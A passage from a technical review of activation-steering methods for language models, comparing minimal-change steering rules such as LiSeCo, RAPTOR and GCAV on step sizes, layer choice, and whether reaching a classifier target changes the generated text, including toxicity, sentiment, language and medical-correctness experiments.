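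A change made at layer 10 carries over to layer 11, but it may have less effect on layer 11's classifier, which has different weights. If the two weight vectors have the same length and the cosine between them is 0.6, a change that raises the logit by 5 at layer 10 raises it by 3 at layer 11. Layer 11's attention and feed-forward steps also respond to the changed activation, which can add to the effect or cancel part of it.

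This layer-by-layer approach can move activations farther than necessary. Suppose the logit must be at least 2 at layers 10 and 11, both weight vectors have length one, and the logits without steering are 2 and −1, respectively. The rule makes no change at layer 10, which already meets the target, and moves the activation by 3 at layer 11. But if each unit of movement at layer 10 raises the logit at layer 11 by 2, moving the activation by 1.5 at layer 10 would meet both targets with half the movement.

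*Linearly Controlled Language Generation with Performative Guarantees* (Cheng, Baroni and Amo Alonso, 2024), the paper behind LiSeCo, measures the total change by adding up the squared lengths of the steps. By that measure, the rule's single step of 3 comes to 9, and the step of 1.5 comes to 2.25. The best combination, 1.2 at layer 10 and 0.6 at layer 11, has a total of 1.8. Finding it would require knowing how layer 11 will respond before acting at layer 10.

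Even the smallest total movement might not disturb the text the least. The sum gives a unit of movement at layer 2 the same weight as a unit at layer 30, although activations at the two layers may differ greatly in size.

### How far RAPTOR moves activations

Gao and colleagues logged every step in their eight steering runs, which used target probabilities of 0.9999 and 0.0001. Each run covered up to 26 layers, with 64 prompts per layer. The table shows how many layer-prompt pairs needed a change and how far the activations moved.

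| Run | Layers | Pairs moved | Median distance | 90th percentile | Longest distance (layer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From true to false statements | 9–26 | 83% | 10.5 | 66.5 | 97.5 (25) |
| From false to true statements | 9–26 | 56% | 6.9 | 59.3 | 81.5 (23) |
| Toward hate speech | 1–26 | 65% | 6.8 | 49.0 | 67.5 (22) |
| Away from hate speech | 1–26 | 54% | 4.7 | 24.5 | 249 (26) |
| Toward sarcasm | 1–26 | 72% | 8.8 | 28.0 | 143 (25) |
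| Away from sarcasm | 1–26 | 63% | 6.2 | 30.8 | 211 (26) |
| Toward negative sentiment | 1–26 | 62% | 3.6 | 21.3 | 184 (25) |
| Toward positive sentiment | 3–26 | 79% | 12.4 | 29.3 | 130 (26) |

In every run, the longest distance occurred between layers 22 and 26. The longest overall, 249, is more than 50 times the median for its run. The medians probably understate the typical step because they include pairs that didn't move, counted as zero. The 90th percentiles match the figures for individual layers only if those pairs are counted that way.

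These runs show little about how distances vary between prompts. In six of the eight, the share of pairs moved corresponds to a whole number of layers, such as 15 of 18 or 14 of 26. In the same six runs, the median and maximum distances are equal at each of the three hardest layers. Both patterns would appear if the 64 prompts in a run were identical or nearly so, and all moved the same distance at the same layers. Only the sarcasm runs show clear differences between prompts. When steering toward sarcasm, the median distance at layer 25 was 120.5 and the maximum was 143. The very long distances therefore come mostly from particular layers, and the runs are weak evidence that the rule adapts usefully to different inputs.

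### Do early changes carry forward?

The share of pairs moved could show whether a change at one layer helps meet the target at later layers, but only if the later activations are measured with the earlier changes in place. Gao and colleagues count a pair as unmoved if its "baseline (unsteered) state" already meets the target. This could mean the activation just before any change at that layer, or the activation in a separate run without steering. Their loop suggests the first, but the description is ambiguous.

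In the hate-speech runs, steering toward hate speech left 9 of 26 layers unchanged, and steering away from it left 12 unchanged. Both runs seem to have used the same neutral prompts. If the figures came from an unsteered model, its classifiers would have been almost certain of hate speech at 9 layers and almost certain of its absence at 12 others. This result is easier to explain if earlier steps had already moved the activations toward each target, although poorly calibrated classifiers could also produce it.

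If so, early changes carried forward far enough to meet later targets in at most 17 to 46 percent of pairs. The true share is probably lower, since some activations would have met the target anyway. The effect may have mostly lasted in the other pairs too, because the rule stops exactly at the target and even a tiny loss at the next layer requires another step. For example, an activation at a probability of 0.9999 has a logit of 9.21. If the next classifier gives it a logit of 9.0, its probability is 0.99988 and it has to move again.

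A more informative test would steer at a single layer, such as layer 10, and compare the logits at all later layers with those from an unsteered run. The effect in *Stories in Space* fades quickly, which suggests that repeated steps are sometimes necessary.

### Distance and activation size

A distance of 249 is hard to interpret without knowing the length of the activation. Each layer adds to the running sum, so activations tend to get longer with depth, and the same step changes a late activation proportionally less. If activations at layer 26 typically had a length of 500, a step of 249 would be about half that length, close to the useful range in Louapre's Eiffel Tower experiment. If their typical length were 100, the step would be about two and a half times their length, well above that range. Gao and colleagues don't report these lengths.

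Classifier weights also tend to have smaller norms where activations have larger norms, so the rule's steps grow in proportion to the activations. Part of the increase in step size in late layers may therefore be harmless.

Growth in activation size is unlikely to explain all of it. In the run that steered away from hate speech, activations moved by 249 at layer 26 but by at most 24.5 at layer 25, so their size would have to increase about tenfold within one layer. Classifier training may explain it better. RAPTOR tunes the ridge penalty separately at each layer, and a strong penalty at layer 26 would lengthen the step. The activation's logit may also have been unusually far from the target.

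Dividing each distance by the typical activation length at that layer would help separate these causes, as would dividing it by the activations' spread along the steering direction, which Bonás and colleagues do in PRISM. Either ratio would also allow the same relative cap on steps at every layer.

### How many layers to control

Cheng and colleagues varied which layers LiSeCo intervened on while steering three models from English to Spanish. They used a separate classifier to estimate the probability that each output was in Spanish, and another language model, Qwen 2.5 3B, to measure perplexity.

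| Layers controlled | Spanish: Llama 3 8B | Spanish: Gemma 2 2B | Spanish: Mistral 7B | Perplexity: Llama | Perplexity: Gemma | Perplexity: Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First layer only | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 10.6 | 10.2 | 16.2 |
| Middle layer only | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 9.0 | 11.1 | 8.6 |
| Last layer only | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 8.6 | 10.6 | 7.8 |
| Layers before layer 8 | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.76 | 14.1 | 10.7 | 19.5 |
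| Layer 8 onwards | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 11.0 | 10.6 | 11.8 |
| All layers | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 21.5 | 10.4 | 41.8 |

Values near 0.45 probably mean that steering had no effect. Half the prompts in the language test set were already in Spanish, so even an unsteered model would write a lot of Spanish. In Gemma, three different choices of layers gave exactly 0.456.

Cheng and colleagues recommend steering from layer 8 onwards, which is roughly where classifier accuracy levels off. Compared with this, steering all layers produced hardly any more Spanish, but it nearly doubled perplexity in Llama and more than tripled it in Mistral. Gemma's perplexity barely changed. Cheng and colleagues suggest that changes to the first layers do more harm because those layers are still building a representation of the input's meaning.

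It is less clear from the experiment how many layers are necessary. In Llama and Mistral, the band from layer 8 onwards contains 24 layers, three times as many as the early band, so its advantage could come from its position or its size. Llama's middle layer alone did almost as well as the whole early band. Testing eight consecutive layers in the middle of the network would separate the effect of position from that of number, and might show that fewer layers work as well.

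### Running time

Cheng and colleagues call LiSeCo's added running time negligible but don't give a measured figure. The number of operations supports their claim. At each intervention layer, the rule takes one dot product to compute the logit and, if it changes the activation, one scaled addition. For Llama 3 8B, with 4,096 numbers per activation and 24 intervention layers, this comes to about 200,000 multiplications per token, compared with roughly 8 billion for the model itself. The actual delay would depend more on how efficiently the software inserts these operations between layers.

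Most of the computing time is spent before steering begins. Collecting activations took Cheng and colleagues a few hours for each model and dataset, and training each layer's classifier took about two minutes on an NVIDIA A30 graphics processor. They used 24,000 examples for toxicity, but classifiers for Llama trained on only 250 were nearly as accurate.

### From one token to every token

Gao and colleagues define the change for the last token of the input. This change directly affects the prediction of the next token. It affects later predictions only indirectly, through attention to the changed activations and through the words already written. As the answer gets longer, the changed token makes up a smaller share of the context.

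LiSeCo instead repeats the loop over layers for every generated token. Hedström and colleagues do the same with MERA, at every layer and token position. Recomputing the step gives the rule a kind of feedback, because the step shrinks as activations approach the target and becomes zero once they meet it. A fixed coefficient applies the same push whether or not the text has already changed.

With 24 intervention layers and a 100-token answer, the rule can still move activations up to 2,400 times. Each step is the shortest possible for its own layer and token, but nothing limits their total. A larger change at the first few tokens might have made further steering unnecessary.

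Steering every token also requires the classifier to work at token positions where it may not have been tested. LiSeCo's classifiers are trained on the last token of each text, and MERA's error predictors are trained on the token where the model gives its answer. During generation, they must also score commas, articles and half-finished words. Good accuracy at the end of a text doesn't guarantee sensible logits in the middle of a sentence, and the length of every steering step depends on those logits. Measuring accuracy at random positions in held-out texts would be a simple check.

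Repeated steering doesn't always work immediately. Llama and Mistral tended to switch to Spanish right after the prompt, while Gemma needed several tokens. In one example, Gemma continued a sentence about flights in English, began another in English and switched to Spanish halfway through, even though its activations had met the target at every intervention layer from the first generated token. Cheng and colleagues conclude that LiSeCo is better at preventing an unwanted attribute than at removing one already in the prompt. This is probably because the model attends to the prompt when it generates each new token, and the prompt still contains the old attribute.

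The choice of tokens also complicates comparisons between methods. In these experiments, LiSeCo acted on every generated token at every layer from 8 onwards, while the fixed-coefficient baseline, ActAdd, acted on the first token at a single layer. A difference in results could come from the choice of tokens or layers, not just from how each method sets the steering magnitude.

### When a steered model returns to the task

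Steering at every token can also lose its effect partway through an answer. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked five models to explain everyday and academic topics while steering them toward something unrelated. They added a sparse autoencoder feature at one layer on every generated token. They set the strength for each feature so that a judge model scored first attempts at an answer 30 out of 100 on average.

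Llama-3.3-70B's responses sometimes broke off with a phrase such as "wait, that's not right" and started again while steering continued. This happened in 7.4 percent of 4,877 responses. The final attempt scored higher than the first in 3.8 percent of all responses, or about half of those with restarts. The four smaller models restarted in at most 1.2 percent of responses. No restarts occurred in 7,892 trials without steering.

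In one example, the first answer to a question about probability was about standing, sitting and lying down, and it scored 0. After a restart, the answer scored 75 but contained a stray reference to Snell's law from optics.

McKenzie and colleagues also varied the steering strength and found that successful restarts were most common slightly below the calibrated level. Weaker steering caused less drift from the topic, and stronger steering led to repetition. Contrastive vectors made from Wikipedia text gave a similar success rate of 3.6 percent, so the effect wasn't specific to sparse autoencoders.

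To find out what triggers a restart, McKenzie and colleagues took the first 500 to 2,000 characters of steered answers and gave them to the unsteered model as the start of its answer. It restarted in 7 to 13.5 percent of cases, and about 95 percent of those restarts improved the answer. In the matching steered runs, the model restarted in 2 to 3 percent of cases, and only about half of those restarts improved the answer. Off-topic text is therefore enough to trigger a restart, and the model doesn't need to detect the steering itself. Continued steering makes recovery harder.

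A second control tested whether on-topic text is enough to keep the answer on track after a restart. It used 447 successful recoveries and scored only the text that followed. Steered answers with no on-topic opening averaged 8.7. Steered continuations of an on-topic opening written by the unsteered model averaged 30.4. The text that followed the original restarts averaged 54.5.

On-topic context accounts for about half the improvement. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the wording of the correction or some internal mechanism may explain the rest. Selection may also contribute, because a recovery counts as successful only if the later attempt scores higher. The original texts had therefore already passed a quality test that the new continuations had not.

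There is some evidence that the model's internal features contribute to self-correction. Setting 26 features associated with self-correction to zero reduced the rate of successful restarts from 3.8 to 2.8 percent, while removing random features with similar activity did not reduce it. On 20 new prompts, removing the 26 features cut the success rate by 30 to 45 percent. These features account for only part of the behaviour, and McKenzie and colleagues don't claim to have found a dedicated monitoring circuit.

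Prompting had a larger effect. Telling the model to stop and get back on track if it drifted off-topic raised the rate of restarts from 7.4 to 31.7 percent, and of successful restarts from 3.8 to 14.8 percent. An ordinary system prompt that tells a model to stay on task might therefore weaken steering, at least when the steering pulls the model off-topic.

These rates may not carry over to the minimal-change rule, because the experiments used preset strengths at one layer and concepts unrelated to the question. Making an answer less toxic doesn't have to take it off topic, so there may be less to correct. The count covers only explicit restarts, so it misses gradual recoveries.

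A rule that recomputes its steps could also behave differently after a restart. If returning to the task lowers the logit of a concept that the rule is meant to strengthen, the next step becomes longer. The longer step could prevent the recovery or push the activation far enough to damage the text. Recording the step lengths before and after each restart would show whether they increase.

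## Whether reaching the target changes what the model does

The minimal-change rule guarantees the classifier's score, but only experiments can show whether the model then writes less toxic or more accurate text. The text closely matches the score in some experiments, such as those that switch a model to Spanish, but hardly matches it in others, such as attempts to correct a model's medical reasoning.

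### From activation to text

Suppose a scorer rates finished texts for toxicity, and let A(h) be the average score of the texts that the model would write from activation h. A small step of length α along the concept activation vector changes A by about

α · ‖∇A‖ · cos θ,

where ∇A is the gradient of A, which points in the direction where the score rises fastest, and θ is the angle between that direction and the concept activation vector. The formula for α doesn't involve θ. If the two directions are at right angles, the activation reaches its target while the toxicity of the text stays about the same. Most pairs of directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles, so a useful cosine can't be taken for granted.

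An example with two coordinates shows how this could happen. Suppose toxic prompts raise both, but the first only reflects swear words in the prompt, while the second determines how hostile the reply will be. A classifier with w = (3, 1) relies mostly on the first. To lower its logit by 5, the rule subtracts 1.5 from the first coordinate and only 0.5 from the second. If the classifier instead used only the second coordinate, with a weight of 1, the rule would subtract 5 from it. Choosing the shortest step can make the problem worse because it changes the coordinates with the largest weights most, regardless of their effect on the text.

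Cheng and Amo Alonso give a sufficient condition for the guarantee to extend to the output. In the notation used here, it is

P(h) = A(h) for every possible activation h.

If the classifier's score always equals the score that the finished text will get, then keeping the classifier's score in a range keeps the text's score in the same range. This condition is much harder to meet than high accuracy on held-out examples. It must hold even for activations that the model never produces on its own, including those that steering creates, and it requires a linear function and a sigmoid to reproduce the combined effect of all the remaining layers and the scorer. Cheng and Amo Alonso acknowledge that such strong assumptions rarely hold in practice. They reserve the word "control" for interventions with a formal guarantee, and their guarantee covers only the activations.

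Steering can be useful under a much weaker condition. It is enough if the text's score tends to fall when the target falls.

### Text that follows the target part of the way

LiSeCo meets this weaker condition. Cheng and Amo Alonso took the target ranges that the classifier probabilities had reached every time and checked the generated text. For sentiment and toxicity, the unsteered model had continued half the test prompts in a negative or toxic way. Lower targets produced fewer negative, toxic or English continuations in all three models.

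The share of such continuations did not equal the target, however, and the size of the effect depended on the attribute. The share covered almost the whole range from 0 to 1 for language, less of it for sentiment, and the least for toxicity. Even the most extreme targets left some toxic and some negative texts. Cheng and Amo Alonso rule out the type of training label as the explanation, because toxicity and language both had labels close to 0 or 1 but showed the smallest and largest effects.

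The shortfall also cannot come from a disagreement about what counts as toxic, because the same scorer labelled the classifiers' training texts and graded the outputs. This should favour LiSeCo, but some outputs were still toxic.

The toxicity result is also less certain than the paper suggests. There were only 160 to 186 prompts per model, and Cheng and Amo Alonso call the changes at extreme targets significant because the error bars, which show one standard error, don't overlap. If two such bars are equally long and just fail to overlap, the p-value is about 0.16, so a lack of overlap alone doesn't establish significance. The actual gaps may be wider.

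Spanish was the clearest success, but it also shows that reaching the target may not change what the model does. Cheng and Amo Alonso applied the same classifiers to English texts unlike the training data, using 100 examples of each kind. The English texts had a target probability of at most 0.005 at every layer from 8 onwards. The table gives the average probability that the output was in Spanish, as measured by a separate language classifier.

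| Prompts | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 2B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training data | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Poems | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| European Parliament proceedings | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| Code | 0.89 | 0.29 | 0.93 |

Gemma's activations met the target on code, as they did on other inputs, because the formula works for any input. But most of the output wasn't recognisably Spanish. Some of the drop may come from the language classifier, which has little natural language to classify when a text is mostly programming keywords. Programming keywords can't explain the drop on parliamentary speeches. Gemma often wrote in another Romance language, such as French or Portuguese.

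### RAPTOR's targets and its judged texts

Gao and colleagues report the sharpest contrast between reaching the target and changing what the model does. Every activation in their eight steering runs reached its target. They then asked a language model to judge steered texts without telling it which method had produced them.

The judge evaluation used 100 neutral film-review prompts with three random seeds each, for 300 cases. The judge first discarded invalid outputs, which left 265 cases it could evaluate and 160 in which the output was valid under every condition. It scored the remaining outputs from 1 to 10. For comparison, Gao and colleagues steered with GCS's averaged directions, using the same rule for the magnitude.

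| Score | Unsteered | GCS | RAPTOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of the target sentiment | 1.74 | 2.14 | 2.88 |
| Overall steering success | 5.61 | 5.76 | 6.05 |
| Output quality | not scored | 7.88 | 7.91 |
| Naturalness | not scored | 7.89 | 7.93 |

RAPTOR raised sentiment strength by 1.14 points, about an eighth of the scale, but the steered texts still expressed the target sentiment only weakly. The overall "steering success" score rose by 0.44, which is hard to interpret because unsteered texts with almost none of the target sentiment already averaged 5.61. That score must also depend on something other than the target sentiment, so sentiment strength is the better measure.

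The scores for the 160 cases may also make steering look better than it is. If some of the other 140 were dropped because steering had ruined the text, the scores leave out those failures. A count of invalid outputs for each method would show whether this happened. Gao and colleagues also don't report the spread of the scores, so small differences such as 5.61 against 5.76 could be noise.

They conclude that RAPTOR's better control of the classifier score carries over to the text. But GCS set its steering magnitude with the same rule, and that rule would bring any suitable linear score to its target. If so, the difference between 2.14 and 2.88 comes from the directions and the distances they required, not from how reliably each method hit its target.

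The paper prints one example from each of the eight runs. Steering toward negative sentiment replaced a mostly favourable film review with a complaint about a mediocre thriller. But steering toward hate speech, with a target probability of 0.9999, produced "Understanding diverse perspectives fosters a richer and more inclusive society." A single example can't show how often this happened, but it shows that an extreme classifier score can occur with the opposite behaviour.

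### Style and short facts

Sentiment and language affect a whole text. *Steering LLMs' Behavior with Concept Activation Vectors*, a 2025 study on the blog track of the machine-learning conference ICLR, tried the rule on a wider range of behaviours, mostly with Llama 3 8B Instruct. Earlier work had used the technique to weaken models' safety training. The study trained each classifier on 50 ordinary instructions and 50 modified ones, such as the same kinds of instructions with a request to answer in Python, and tested it on another 100.

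Steering produced broad changes of style. The model wrote Python in response to questions unrelated to programming, answered English questions in French, told jokes, and wrote in a childish or fairy-tale style. Steering took a few tokens to have an effect and worked better in longer responses.

Narrow changes mostly failed, even though the classifiers were highly accurate and the study tried several target probabilities. They included making the model:

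- give a different name for itself
- play a character from a particular video game
- repeat every word twice
- include a certain symbol in its answer
- act as if it had forgotten the Bible

Steering with a classifier for the claim that 9.11 is less than 9.8 gave ambiguous results. Target probabilities of 1 and 99 percent led to opposite answers, and less extreme targets seemed to have no effect. The unsteered model was inconsistent on such comparisons, so it is hard to say what steering contributed.

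Steering failed to make the model repeat its words or add the symbol. But when the prompt asked for either behaviour, steering in the opposite direction stopped the model from doing it. Steering with classifiers trained on other concepts did not have this effect, so it was specific to these two directions.

ICLR Blogposts presents example outputs but no success rates, so the boundary between style and facts is rough. The failed concepts also differ from the successful ones in more than length. A model already has many ways to sound childish, but one direction would have to specify an exact name or symbol. Scoring 100 outputs for each concept at each target would show whether the narrow changes work rarely or never.

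### Correctness that a classifier can read but steering can't improve

Correct reasoning is a harder goal than a change of style, and the negative results are more systematic. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, Liu (2026) sampled ten answers from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to each multiple-choice medical question in the training set. Liu looked for "overthinking", where the model gets a question right in at least six of the ten attempts but reaches a wrong answer in another after a long chain of reasoning. These mistakes seem a promising target for steering, since the model can evidently answer the question.

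A linear classifier distinguished overthinking from other mistakes with 71.6 percent accuracy, modestly better than the 66.7 percent from always guessing the larger class. The abstract calls the 71.6 percent balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on the two classes, but the body of the paper gives the balanced figure as 62.3 percent. Another classifier separated overthinking from correct answers better, with 81.5 percent accuracy at its best layer.

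Liu then tried 29 fixed steering settings on the same model. Each added one preset vector per layer, and the settings differed in direction, layer and strength. None reliably improved accuracy on the test questions, and seven reduced it by 3 to 12 percentage points. The table shows some of the results as percentage-point differences from an unsteered run. Liu tested most settings on all 1,273 questions.

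| Steering vector | Strength | Change in accuracy | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means for each type of mistake | 1.5 | −0.2 | 0.95 |
| Difference of means shared by all types | 1.5 | −12.1 | below 0.001 |
| Weights of the 81.5 percent classifier | 1.5 | +1.5 | 0.30 |
| Weights of the 81.5 percent classifier | 3.0 | −3.8 | 0.01 |
| Difference of means at five layers | 1.5 | −1.6 | 0.28 |
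| Vectors from the end of the prompt | 1.5 | +1.6 | 0.24 |

Many answers changed even where the net effect was near zero. In the first row, the steered model correctly answered 32 percent of the questions that the unsteered model got wrong, but it missed 17 percent of those the unsteered model got right. The unsteered model had almost twice as many right answers as wrong ones, so the gains and losses nearly cancelled. This is roughly what one would expect if steering changed answers without regard to whether they were correct. Some answers would also have changed without steering, because each run samples its answers at random.

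A single comparison can't rule out a small benefit. For the first row, the 95 percent interval runs from −2.8 to +2.4 points. Liu calculates that 29 near-zero results would be extremely unlikely if steering helped by 2.5 points, but the calculation appears to treat the settings as independent, even though they share test questions and many of their vectors are related. The agreement between them is still informative, and nine settings on a Qwen model also produced changes of less than one point.

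Of Liu's methods, the one closest to the minimal-change rule used a classifier to decide when to steer. At each token, the classifier estimated the probability that the answer would be correct, and the method steered only if that probability was low. On 300 questions, the unsteered model scored 60.0 percent, and constant steering reduced this to 52.0 percent. The four versions with a classifier trigger scored between 57.0 and 62.7 percent, and none differed reliably from no steering.

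The best of the four corrected 45 wrong answers and made 37 correct ones wrong. The interval for the net gain is roughly −3 to +9 points, so a worthwhile improvement is still possible. The trigger clearly did less damage than constant steering, but that is a low standard for success.

The trigger was also unreliable in the middle of an answer, because Liu had trained the classifier only on the last token of complete answers. The classifier gave 93 percent of tokens a probability of correctness below 0.5, so steering was on almost all the time. With a threshold of 0.3, steering was still on for 61 percent of tokens.

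To check that the software worked, Liu steered the same model toward refusing requests. On 50 borderline prompts, refusals rose from 4 to 9 at the best setting tested, while steering away from refusal left the number about the same. Steering toward refusal produced more refusals than steering away on seven prompts, and fewer on none. This control shows that the code could change behaviour in the intended direction. But it doesn't closely match the medical tests, because it used strengths of up to 6 at late layers, while they used strengths of up to 3, mostly at middle layers.

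Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, found a similar pattern in Ouro-RLTT, a model that passes every token through the same 48 layers four times. On synthetic logic questions, a linear classifier that read the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning predicted whether the eventual answer would be correct with an AUC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for predictions based on the model's confidence in its own tokens. Part of the classifier's advantage may come from recognising hard questions, but on a second set of questions it also scored the correct answer above an incorrect answer to the same question in 74 percent of pairs.

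Kirin tried seven ways of choosing a steering direction, including classifier weights, a difference of means and three small trained networks. None consistently raised the success rate. Kirin compared only two of them with random directions. One was the gradient of a classifier's score, which did no better than a random direction. The other was a network trained by trial and error to earn a reward for success. On 12 new tasks with four attempts each, the model succeeded in 23 of 48 attempts (0.479) when steered by this network, 22 (0.458) with a random direction and 21 (0.438) without steering.

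These results are weak evidence that steering can't work. Some comparisons used only six tasks, and the pushes were tiny and applied only at the last token of the prompt. The directions also came from older classifiers rather than the one that predicted success early in the reasoning. Liu's tests are much more informative because they covered far more questions and used pushes that clearly changed the answers.

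In both studies, the classifiers were useful for deciding which answers to trust. When Liu kept only the 60 percent of test answers with the highest classifier scores, accuracy rose by 5.5 points to 72.3 percent. On the logic task, Kirin kept the top 70 percent, using a classifier that read the whole reasoning, and reached 92.6 percent, compared with 88.4 percent from ranking by simple features such as length and token confidence. The classifiers therefore detected something about correctness, but moving activations along the directions tested did not improve accuracy.

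### Why the text may not follow

One possible reason is that the classifier relies on a feature that accompanies the concept in the training data but doesn't produce the behaviour. If so, steering should bring out whatever distinguished the positive from the negative training examples, even if that isn't the concept. Steering with two classifiers for the same concept should also have different effects if they were trained on different examples.

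The language experiments fit both predictions. LiSeCo's classifier learned only to tell English from Spanish, and it could do so by detecting text that isn't English, which includes French as well as Spanish. When ICLR Blogposts steered toward Arabic, the model sometimes answered in Indonesian, Spanish, Italian or Russian, and more extreme targets didn't always produce more Arabic. A simple test of this explanation would be to add other languages to the examples that lack the concept.

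For French, the study built training data either by adding a request for a French answer to an English instruction or by translating the instruction. Both resulting classifiers were accurate, but the one trained on translations steered better and left less English in the answers. The best target for the probability of an ordinary English instruction was about 10 percent with translations and 25 percent with added requests.

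Medical correctness may have a similar problem. The classifier identified overthinking with a balanced accuracy of only 54.4 percent before the model started to answer, compared with 62.3 percent at the end, so part of the signal appears during the reasoning. That part may reflect a mistake the model has already written down, and changing the signal wouldn't undo the mistake. In Kirin's logic task, a fine-tuned language model that saw only the visible text predicted success about as well as the classifier, which also suggests that much of the signal reflects what the model has already written.

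Another explanation is that later layers don't use the direction. If so, the push should fade in later layers and the text should change little. *Stories in Space* found such fading after steering at a single layer. Liu's results fit less well, because several of the directions caused clear damage. Liu also multiplied the overthinking direction by the model's output matrix and found that the highest-scoring words were unrelated to medicine or correctness. This rules out an obvious direct effect on word choice, but later layers could still use the direction in other ways.

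Liu favours a third account, in which the direction overlaps with something the model needs to answer. Steering would then correct some answers and spoil others, and stronger steering would do more harm, both of which happened. Removing the overthinking direction from the activations also lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while removing each of ten random directions raised it by 0.3 points on average. Liu notes that the direction might itself be part of correct reasoning, which the experiment can't distinguish from overlap. The removed direction was a difference of means, so the result doesn't show that classifier weights have the same problem.

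Liu measures overlap by calculating how much of a direction remains after subtracting its projection onto the average direction for three types of mistake. About 12 percent of the overthinking direction's squared length remains, compared with 99.9 percent for refusal. The comparison favours refusal, because overthinking is one of the three directions in the average and refusal isn't. When Liu adds refusal to the average, the figures become 34 percent for overthinking and 85 percent for refusal. Refusal still has the higher figure, but two concepts are too few to show that overlap predicts whether steering works.

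Finally, the behaviour may need several directions at once. Removing one of them could then stop the behaviour, while adding that one alone wouldn't produce it. ICLR Blogposts found this asymmetry for repeated words and the special symbol. If so, steering several directions together should also work in cases where steering one fails.

Liu tested subspaces built from up to five directions and found no improvement. But each test projected a correction onto the subspace and added the same resulting vector to every question, so it still steered with a single vector. A stronger test would choose how much of each direction to add for each input, as GCAV's joint calculation does.

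These explanations can all be true of different concepts, or even of the same one, but each has a different remedy. A correlate requires better training examples, fading requires intervening at other layers, overlap requires a direction that avoids what the model needs, and a missing ingredient requires more directions. Raising the classifier score would not by itself help with any of them.

### Better directions and nonlinear methods

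The negative results may show only the limits of particular vectors. Both RAPTOR's advantage over GCS and the results from the two French classifiers suggest that the choice of direction matters, even when the rule for the distance stays the same. MERA sometimes raised accuracy by steering along a linear predictor of error, though many of its gains came from very poor starting points. The medical mistakes are also fixable in principle. When Liu sampled ten answers to each test question and took the most common one, accuracy rose by 7.4 points to 72.7 percent, with ten times the computation.

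Liu's best steering result came from a small neural network that takes the 4,096-dimensional activation at layer 16, passes it through a 64-unit layer, and outputs a change to add back. Liu trained it to move overthinking activations toward the average activation of correct answers, with a penalty for altering activations that were already correct. On the full test set, accuracy rose from 66.8 to 69.7 percent. The network corrected 140 wrong answers and made 104 correct ones wrong (p = 0.025).

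The gain is small enough to need replication. The unsteered model's accuracy ranged from 64.0 to 67.4 percent across Liu's steering runs, and the network was one of many methods in the paper. Even a real gain wouldn't prove that a nonlinear method is necessary, because the network differs from a fixed vector both in being nonlinear and in adapting its change to each activation. The natural comparison is with a linear method that also adapts, such as the minimal-change rule.

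Kirin suspects that nothing in training connected these directions to the model's success, and tried to create a connection by briefly fine-tuning the model to pair a direction with correct answers and its opposite with incorrect ones. Adding the direction afterwards raised success by 0.8 percentage points on 90 new questions, while in a control with randomly assigned signs it lowered success by 1.1 points. The difference was well within the noise, and both fine-tuned models were less accurate than the original even without steering. Kirin also cites work from 2026 that improved results on long problems by steering along the paths activations take during correct solutions, so correctness may be steerable with directions that change as the reasoning proceeds.

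Neither Liu nor Kirin applied the minimal-change rule itself to correctness. That test would require training the classifier on tokens from throughout the answers, sweeping the target probability from mild to extreme, and plotting accuracy against the classifier's probability after steering. Random pushes of the same length would show how much of any effect comes from the direction, and a second unsteered run would show how many answers change by chance. If the classifier's probability rose to its target while accuracy stayed flat, the rule would have worked as intended and the problem would be the direction.

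## Adaptive and fixed magnitudes compared on text quality

Computing a magnitude for each input is worthwhile if it gives more control for the same damage to the text, or the same control for less damage. GCAV's experiments on Llama 2 suggest that it does, but they change several things at once. Other experiments that add an adaptive scale to an otherwise unchanged method give better evidence, though they measure damage mostly on text that needed no steering.

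### GCAV and fixed addition

Zhang and colleagues tested toxicity reduction on two sets of 1,000 prompts, the most toxic ones in a public collection and a random sample. An online service, Perspective API, scored the toxicity of the replies from 0 to 1. The baseline was ActAdd, which uses a fixed coefficient. The two versions of GCAV set the magnitude by the same rule but used different classifiers. The GCAV-Input classifier was trained on all the contrasting prompts, and the GCAV-Output classifier only on those whose responses matched their labels. The table shows the results for Llama 2 7B Chat.

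| Method | Toxicity, most toxic prompts | Perplexity | Toxicity, random prompts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.181 | 13.7 | 0.096 | 19.2 |
| Prompt asking for non-toxic text | 0.191 | 60.0 | 0.101 | 18.3 |
| ActAdd | 0.162 | 34.1 | 0.085 | 12.6 |
| GCAV-Input | 0.123 | 8.2 | 0.067 | 9.5 |
| GCAV-Output | 0.088 | 21.3 | 0.062 | 6.1 |

On the most toxic prompts, GCAV-Output cut toxicity by about half and ActAdd by about a tenth. Both versions of GCAV also had lower perplexity than ActAdd on both sets of prompts.

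The results are weaker on the base Llama 2 7B model, which has had no safety training. On the most toxic prompts, toxicity was 0.415 without steering, 0.403 with ActAdd, 0.349 with GCAV-Input and 0.396 with GCAV-Output. GCAV-Output, which worked best on the chat model, barely helped. On random prompts, both GCAV versions lowered toxicity only from 0.112 to about 0.100 and slightly raised perplexity.

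In the sentiment task, the model had to continue 1,000 negative film reviews in a positive tone. On the chat model, GCAV-Output succeeded in 55.7 percent of cases with a perplexity of 5.1, and ActAdd in 42.4 percent with a perplexity of 24.9. Prompting for a positive continuation succeeded in 52.8 percent with a perplexity of 2.7. With 1,000 reviews, GCAV-Output's lead over prompting could be due to chance. On the base model, all the methods had success rates between 45.5 and 49.6 percent. The method that alters token probabilities had the highest rate, but its perplexity was 45.

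None of these comparisons isolates the effect of magnitude, because GCAV and ActAdd also differ in their directions and the layers they steer. Direction alone can matter, since the two versions of GCAV use the same rule for calculating magnitude but their toxicity scores on the most toxic prompts differ by 0.035, almost as much as the 0.039 between GCAV-Input and ActAdd. A cleaner test would keep GCAV's vectors and layers but give every prompt the average of the calculated magnitudes. GCAV's three-concept experiment and RAPTOR's judged texts don't isolate the effect of magnitude either.

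### When perplexity misleads

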